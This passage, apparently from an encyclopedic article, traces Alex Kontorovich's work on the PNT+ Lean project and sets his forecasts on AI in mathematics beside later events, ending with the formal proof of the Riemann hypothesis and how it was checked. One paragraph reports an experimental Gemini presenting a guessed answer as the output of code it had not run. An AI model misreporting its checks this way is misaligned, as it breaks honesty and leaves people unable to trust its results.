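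Some people compared Gauss's three weeks with the 18 months that PNT+ had taken to reach the medium version. The comparison exaggerates Gauss's advantage, since Gauss started with much of the PNT+ proof. Jason Rute, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that many PNT+ volunteers had been learning Lean as they went. Song and Yao's month in Isabelle also suggests that people can work nearly as fast with a good enough library. Still, Gauss proved in Lean what the volunteers had not, and it soon needed less help. When Math, Inc. later formalized a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, the company gave Gauss only the paper, Poiroux told Scientific American.

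Kontorovich and Tao had known about the result for some weeks. On September 12, the day after the announcement, Kontorovich called it a great achievement that showed how much faster formalization might soon become, but added that there were "many caveats". The same day, in *Merging with Morph* (Morph was the company's earlier name), Kontorovich (2025) asked for a volunteer to copy the missing parts into PNT+. He guessed that they would need only about 1,000 lines, mainly for the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which bounds the size of a function using its real part. He also apologized to Song, who had already claimed that theorem for PNT+. Alastair Irving, one of the volunteers, thought that they would need about half of Gauss's code and that tidying it would be thankless work.

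Tao suggested writing a new blueprint for human formalizers and borrowing Gauss's proofs for the technical steps. He thought human-written or human-edited proofs would be a better starting point for Chebotarev's theorem, though he was happy to leave routine lemmas to AI. Gauss's success also made him realize that PNT+ had unstated goals for how its proofs were organized and how people arrived at them. Buzzard said he was "genuinely scared" that AI companies would prove useful theorems in poor code, publish a blog post and move on. By mid-October Radziwill had rewritten the Borel–Carathéodory proof and submitted it to Mathlib, and had proved a sharper bound than Gauss's for a related result. Kontorovich reviewed the new code more carefully than usual so that it would be fit for Mathlib.

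The Fermat project no longer depends on any of this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a complete Lean proof, written by Claude, that assumes only Lean's standard axioms. The PNT+ project page, *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*, still lists Chebotarev's theorem as a stretch goal.

### Later uses

Other people have built on PNT+. In *PNT+ used to prove irrationality of zeta(3)*, Tao (2025) noted an early example, a formal proof that 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … is irrational. In 2026 the company Axiom Math formalized a much harder theorem, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. In *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues describe a method much like that of PNT+, with AI in place of the volunteers. They wrote a blueprint, had the company's AxiomProver system formalize it using Mathlib and PNT+, then reviewed the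 code and organized it into a library.

Tao launched the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network inside PNT+ in 2025 to formalize a whole literature. The papers it covers replace unspecified constants like C and c with actual numbers, and each relies on numbers from earlier papers, so one arithmetic mistake can spread. IPAM, the mathematics institute at UCLA, argues on its page for the network that this work suits AI because it is tedious and teaches people little. The page lists Math, Inc. as a sponsor. Tao wants a "living spreadsheet" in which improving an early result automatically improves everything that depends on it.

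Tao (2026) reported in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* that the volunteers had formalized several results and found a few errors in published papers, most of them minor. Many published tables were wrong in the last digit because of rounding, so the project now adds a small safety margin to each bound. The project often records a published theorem in Lean before anyone has formalized its proof. Some of these statements were accidentally false, and because anything follows from a false statement, AI tools used them to "prove" later theorems. Reviewers usually noticed because the proofs were suspiciously easy, but they missed a few cases until the proofs of further theorems were also too easy. In August 2026 the network began moving to its own repository.

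Kontorovich has also used Lean to teach. In the fall of 2025 he ran an undergraduate course in real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, as a kind of video game modeled on Buzzard's *Natural Number Game*. At the Simons workshop, he had compared ordinary teaching of proofs to reading out the moves of a chess game, because experts can picture the board but beginners get lost. The screen in the *Real Analysis Game* always shows the current assumptions and what remains to be proved. He wrote simple definitions for the game instead of using Mathlib's, which are too general for students meeting limits for the first time.

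## His arguments and forecasts about AI, compared with events

Kontorovich has set out his views on AI in mathematics at length twice, in notes for a 2023 workshop at the National Academies and in *The Shape of Math To Come*, which he finished in September 2025. Both times he argued that language models would become dependable research tools only when combined with proof assistants. Events have largely supported his view that checking is needed, but not his guesses about how long the hardest problems would remain unsolved.

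### The 2023 notes

In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich worked backwards from possible end goals, which he called Holy Grails. The first was an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof might be a million dense lines that nobody could understand, a "nightmare scenario" in which people like him would spend the rest of their lives working out what it meant. Or it might be clear and beautiful, which could also be a nightmare because he would be out of a job. The second was AI that invented its own definitions and theorems faster than people could follow. He called both goals "distant science fiction".

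He thought a more modest goal was within reach. A mathematician would ask a chatbot about a lemma, and the model would go back and forth with Lean before answering in ordinary language with a formal certificate attached. He conjectured that models trained only on ordinary language would never reason reliably at a professional level, and that the main obstacle was a shortage of formal mathematics to train on. He estimated that existing libraries held about 10 million data points, while models like GPT-4 had needed trillions. He argued that people alone would never write a trillion lines, so AI first had to learn to formalize what mathematicians already knew.

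Neither conjecture has held up well. Kontorovich noted in 2025 that about half of the AI systems that claimed gold-medal scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad worked only in ordinary language. In October 2026, when models were solving hundreds of research problems, Hales gave Mathlib's size as only 2.5 million lines. AI companies may have generated far more formal proofs in private, but the public libraries did not have to grow enormously before models could solve research problems.

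### Long chains of steps

In the 2025 essay he illustrated his worry about reliability with a calculation. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability that it gets 1,000 steps in a row right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. One wrong step can make the rest of a proof worthless, whereas a long poem can still be moving despite one badly chosen word.

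The figure assumes that the model never retries a wrong step. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model tries again until it succeeds, each step takes 1/0.99 attempts on average, so a correct 1,000-step proof takes about 1,010 attempts. An imperfect checker also helps a great deal. If it catches 99 percent of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, the chance that all 1,000 accepted steps are correct is about 90 percent. If it catches only 90 percent of wrong steps, the chance falls to about 36 percent.

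Errors in real proofs are not independent, which can make a long proof either harder or easier to finish. A model that lacks the idea for a step will probably fail at it again. But a wrong step often leads to something absurd a few lines later, and human mathematicians, who also make mistakes, finish long papers by noticing this. Kontorovich used the calculation to argue for checking proofs. It is a good argument for that, but it doesn't limit the length of proof that AI can find. He allowed for some of this, since he expected models to sustain much longer chains of reasoning. When he asked Claude for the value of 0.99^1000, it wrote and ran a short program instead of guessing.

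### A hundred papers a day

His next argument applies even to very reliable models. If a system wrote 100 papers a day and 99 were correct, Kontorovich would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the bad one and might still miss it. Greater accuracy would not help if he still could not tell which papers were wrong. He would much rather have ten papers a year, each with a formal proof, provided he could read the formal statements himself. Human authors make mistakes too, but readers learn to judge them by their exposition and their care with awkward cases. When one system writes everything, he argued, readers can no longer use these signals to tell good papers from bad.

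On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, about a week's output for the system Kontorovich had imagined, which provided something close to a test of his arguments. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI listed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. About 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10 the company had withdrawn three papers, and 14 others had needed repairs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of mistake Kontorovich had warned about.

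Kontorovich was right about the labor involved. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses that week. One mathematician, Henry Wilton, cared about more than a dozen of the problems and expected to need months to check and digest the proofs. He also said the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

But Kontorovich went too far in calling such a system unusable. Specialists can read the papers that matter to them and ignore the rest, and checking a proof is often far easier than finding it. Number theorists worked through the most important proof in the release within two weeks. His worry is more serious when results build on one another. If a paper relies on 100 unchecked papers, each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 percent.

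When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. Kontorovich had attached that condition to his ten papers a year.

### Four agents for translation

In 2025 Kontorovich could not even state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean. He described the problem with two exponential growth rates, δ for new mathematics and ε for formal libraries. As far as he could tell, δ was larger. If that continued, the formalized share of mathematics would shrink in proportion to e^(−(δ − ε)t), and the libraries would never catch up. He therefore wanted AI to translate existing mathematics, and proposed a system of four cooperating agents:

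- The decomposer breaks a written proof into small, explicit steps.
- The translator turns each step into a Lean statement and leaves the proof blank. Lean allows this if the user writes "sorry" where the proof should go.
- The solver tries to fill in the blanks.
- The conductor deals with failures. It can ask for smaller steps or a new translation, or search Mathlib for the result.

He called this "quasi-autoformalization" because a person could step in whenever that was quicker. He tried it with Claude on the textbook proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 = m/n in lowest terms, then m² = 2n², so m is even. Then m² is divisible by 4, so n is even too, which contradicts the choice of lowest terms. Claude split these few lines into 11 lemmas, and the finished Lean proof ran to 140 lines. Mathlib already contained the theorem, so a good conductor would have found it there and needed only one line.

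AI translation improved faster than Kontorovich had planned for. According to Hales, it became practical in 2026. In January Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, and in May a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about five times as long as Mathlib. Mathlib grew only from about 2 million lines to 2.5 million in the year after the essay. Kontorovich had asked for polished code that others could reuse, and such code is still scarce. AI has also raised δ, since it now produces new theorems as well as translations.

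### When would mathematicians switch?

Kontorovich expects mathematicians to adopt Lean because it will save them time, which is also why they adopted the typesetting system LaTeX. He defined a "formalization factor" as the time it takes to discover and formalize a result divided by the time it takes to discover it and write it up in the ordinary way. In 2025 he guessed that the factor was between 10 and 100, depending on the field. By his account, the corresponding ratio for LaTeX fell below 1 around 1990, and nearly everyone switched soon afterwards without any pressure. He thought Lean's libraries could be large enough to reach that point in many core areas in five to ten years.

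In 2026 the Simons Foundation reported a slower-sounding prediction, that Lean would be everywhere in a few generations. This forecast may be compatible with the first, which was about libraries rather than universal use.

One very large result, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has already appeared in formal form before an informal version. Kontorovich had pictured something somewhat different, with mathematicians doing their own research in Lean because it helped them think.

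### Do wrong formal statements matter?

Christian Szegedy, a leader of the team behind the Gauss agent, shocked Kontorovich by telling him that it did not matter if formal statements and definitions were wrong. "Don't you *believe* in mathematics?" he asked. Mathematicians have always revised their definitions. Szegedy thought that people would find and correct a wrong statement if they used it, and that one nobody used would do no harm. He concluded that mathematicians did not need to learn Lean at all.

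Kontorovich gave the example of the Archimedean property, which says that for every ε > 0 there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε. Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, so N = 0 satisfies the statement and gives a trivial, useless proof. Anyone who then tries to use the statement to prove that 1/n approaches 0 will get stuck and realize that N has to be positive.

He still felt personally responsible for every formal statement. He pointed out that if Mathlib's arbitrary value for ζ(1) had happened to be 0, an AI system could have announced a vast, unreadable disproof of the Riemann hypothesis that depended entirely on that value.

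He also did not trust AI to report its own checks accurately. Google DeepMind researchers had told him about an experimental version of Gemini that was asked for the genus of a curve. It wrote correct code for Sage, a mathematics program, and reported that the answer was one, but the mathematicians who had asked knew that it was two. A setting had accidentally cut off the model's access to outside tools, so it had given its best guess as though it had run the code.

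The false statements in PNT+ have since provided evidence for both men's views. Using the statements did reveal that they were false, but in a few cases only after AI tools had relied on them to prove further theorems. Szegedy's approach may be good enough for a growing library, but it is a poor way to certify a famous theorem.

### A short golden age?

In a 2000 essay, the mathematician Tim Gowers imagined a conversation, two or three decades ahead, in which a computer helps a mathematician without doing anything particularly clever. He predicted a golden age of such collaboration but thought it might be brief. Soon only a few outstanding mathematicians would find proofs that computers could not, and eventually the job would be to use theorem-proving machines well and find applications for them.

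Kontorovich was more hopeful, and expected AI to find "hidden low-hanging fruit", problems that remained unsolved only because nobody had the stamina to try the right combination of techniques from distant fields. His example was the finite field Kakeya conjecture, which leading experts had worked on for years before Zeev Dvir solved it in 2008 by elementary means. He thought the truly hard problems would remain, and that people would choose which ones to pursue, notice connections and supply the ideas to guide the search. He fully expected the Riemann hypothesis to stay "formidable even for sophisticated AI systems".

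He made a bolder forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. No AI system could earn a point in 2023, but several claimed gold in 2025. He suggested that by the summer of 2026 the leading systems might no longer compete, because the contest would have become trivial for them. Whether companies enter depends partly on publicity, but he was right that contest problems would soon stop being a serious test of AI.

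Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation in 2026 that mathematicians still have to decide what their taste and values are, because Lean checks only correctness. Lean's limits don't show that language models can't make such judgments, however. Leech and colleagues compared the October release with an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems and found that the release covered 90 of them. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, agreed that people still have to think about what the good conjectures should be. He also felt that the era in which problem-solving ability set mathematicians apart was ending, which is closer to Gowers's forecast.

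### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

"If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Kontorovich said of one of OpenAI's October proofs, referring to the best-known prize in mathematics. He almost certainly meant the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the result that stunned leading mathematicians, according to a summary of the story in The Straits Times.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts of all nontrivial zeros are at most some fixed number below 1. This is weaker than the full hypothesis, which puts them all at one half, but proving it is still a huge advance. Earlier theorems bounded the error in counting primes up to x by x times a factor that shrinks more slowly than any negative power of x. The new result bounds it by x raised to a fixed power below 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number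 theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the quasi version.

Another number theorist, Alexander Dunn, described the proof as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Kontorovich had predicted that AI would do well at this kind of work, but he had not expected it to succeed so close to the Riemann hypothesis. People also guided the AI less than he had imagined. Almost all of OpenAI's results came from a simple prompt, and Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

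### The Riemann hypothesis

His forecast about the full hypothesis held for a little over a year. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it, although the attempt had led to a related result. Alpöge obtained the proof with Claude on November 16 and released it four days later. Few people had expected this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2035 just before the announcement, and the 2040s as recently as July.

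Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He wrote that Claude far outpaced him from there. His part looks much like the role Kontorovich had hoped mathematicians would keep, though it ended before the proof was complete.

The result also looks much like the nightmare Kontorovich described in 2023. He had imagined a proof of a million lines, and Alpöge released one of 17 million. Quanta Magazine reported that Claude's attempts at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge did not share. In a footnote to the 2023 notes, Kontorovich had suggested that another AI might digest such a proof and explain it. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument massively in the near future. Kontorovich does not appear to have commented publicly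 on the proof. He also does not appear to have commented on AI safety beyond mathematics, except to say in 2023 that he had neither the time nor the expertise to discuss "alignment".

### Checking the statement, then the proof

Mathematicians knew within about a day that the proof was correct, unlike the readers in Kontorovich's nightmare. The checkers treated the statement and the proof separately, so a person could judge the statement by reading a few lines, however long the proof was.

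*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which excludes s = 1. The zeta function's arbitrary value there therefore could not have caused the false disproof that Kontorovich imagined. To compare the definition with Alpöge's theorem, Lean users copied the statement into a separate file that relied only on Mathlib and left the proof blank. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had redefined the zeta function.

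Checking the proof took no knowledge of number theory. All 175,187 files of the library compiled, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, an author could have added the hypothesis as an axiom. Sutherland then exported the proof as 62 gigabytes of raw data and ran independent checkers on it. One took 28 minutes and another just over three minutes. The export contained no executable code, so malicious instructions in the original files could not interfere with the checkers. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can never accept a false proof.

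Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to write. The Gemini story shows why those checks alone would not be enough. But dozens of other people also compiled the library and got the same proof file, so nobody had to rely on an AI system's report.

Kontorovich had hoped that certificates like this would let mathematicians use one another's theorems as engineers use standard parts. In graduate school, the only result he was allowed to cite without knowing its proof was the Weil conjectures, proved by Pierre Deligne. The Riemann hypothesis is now an extreme example of such a part. Yang-Hui He explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that Lean users could already assume the hypothesis and rigorously formalize whatever follows from it. They can now replace that assumption with Alpöge's theorem, although no one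 yet fully understands the proof.
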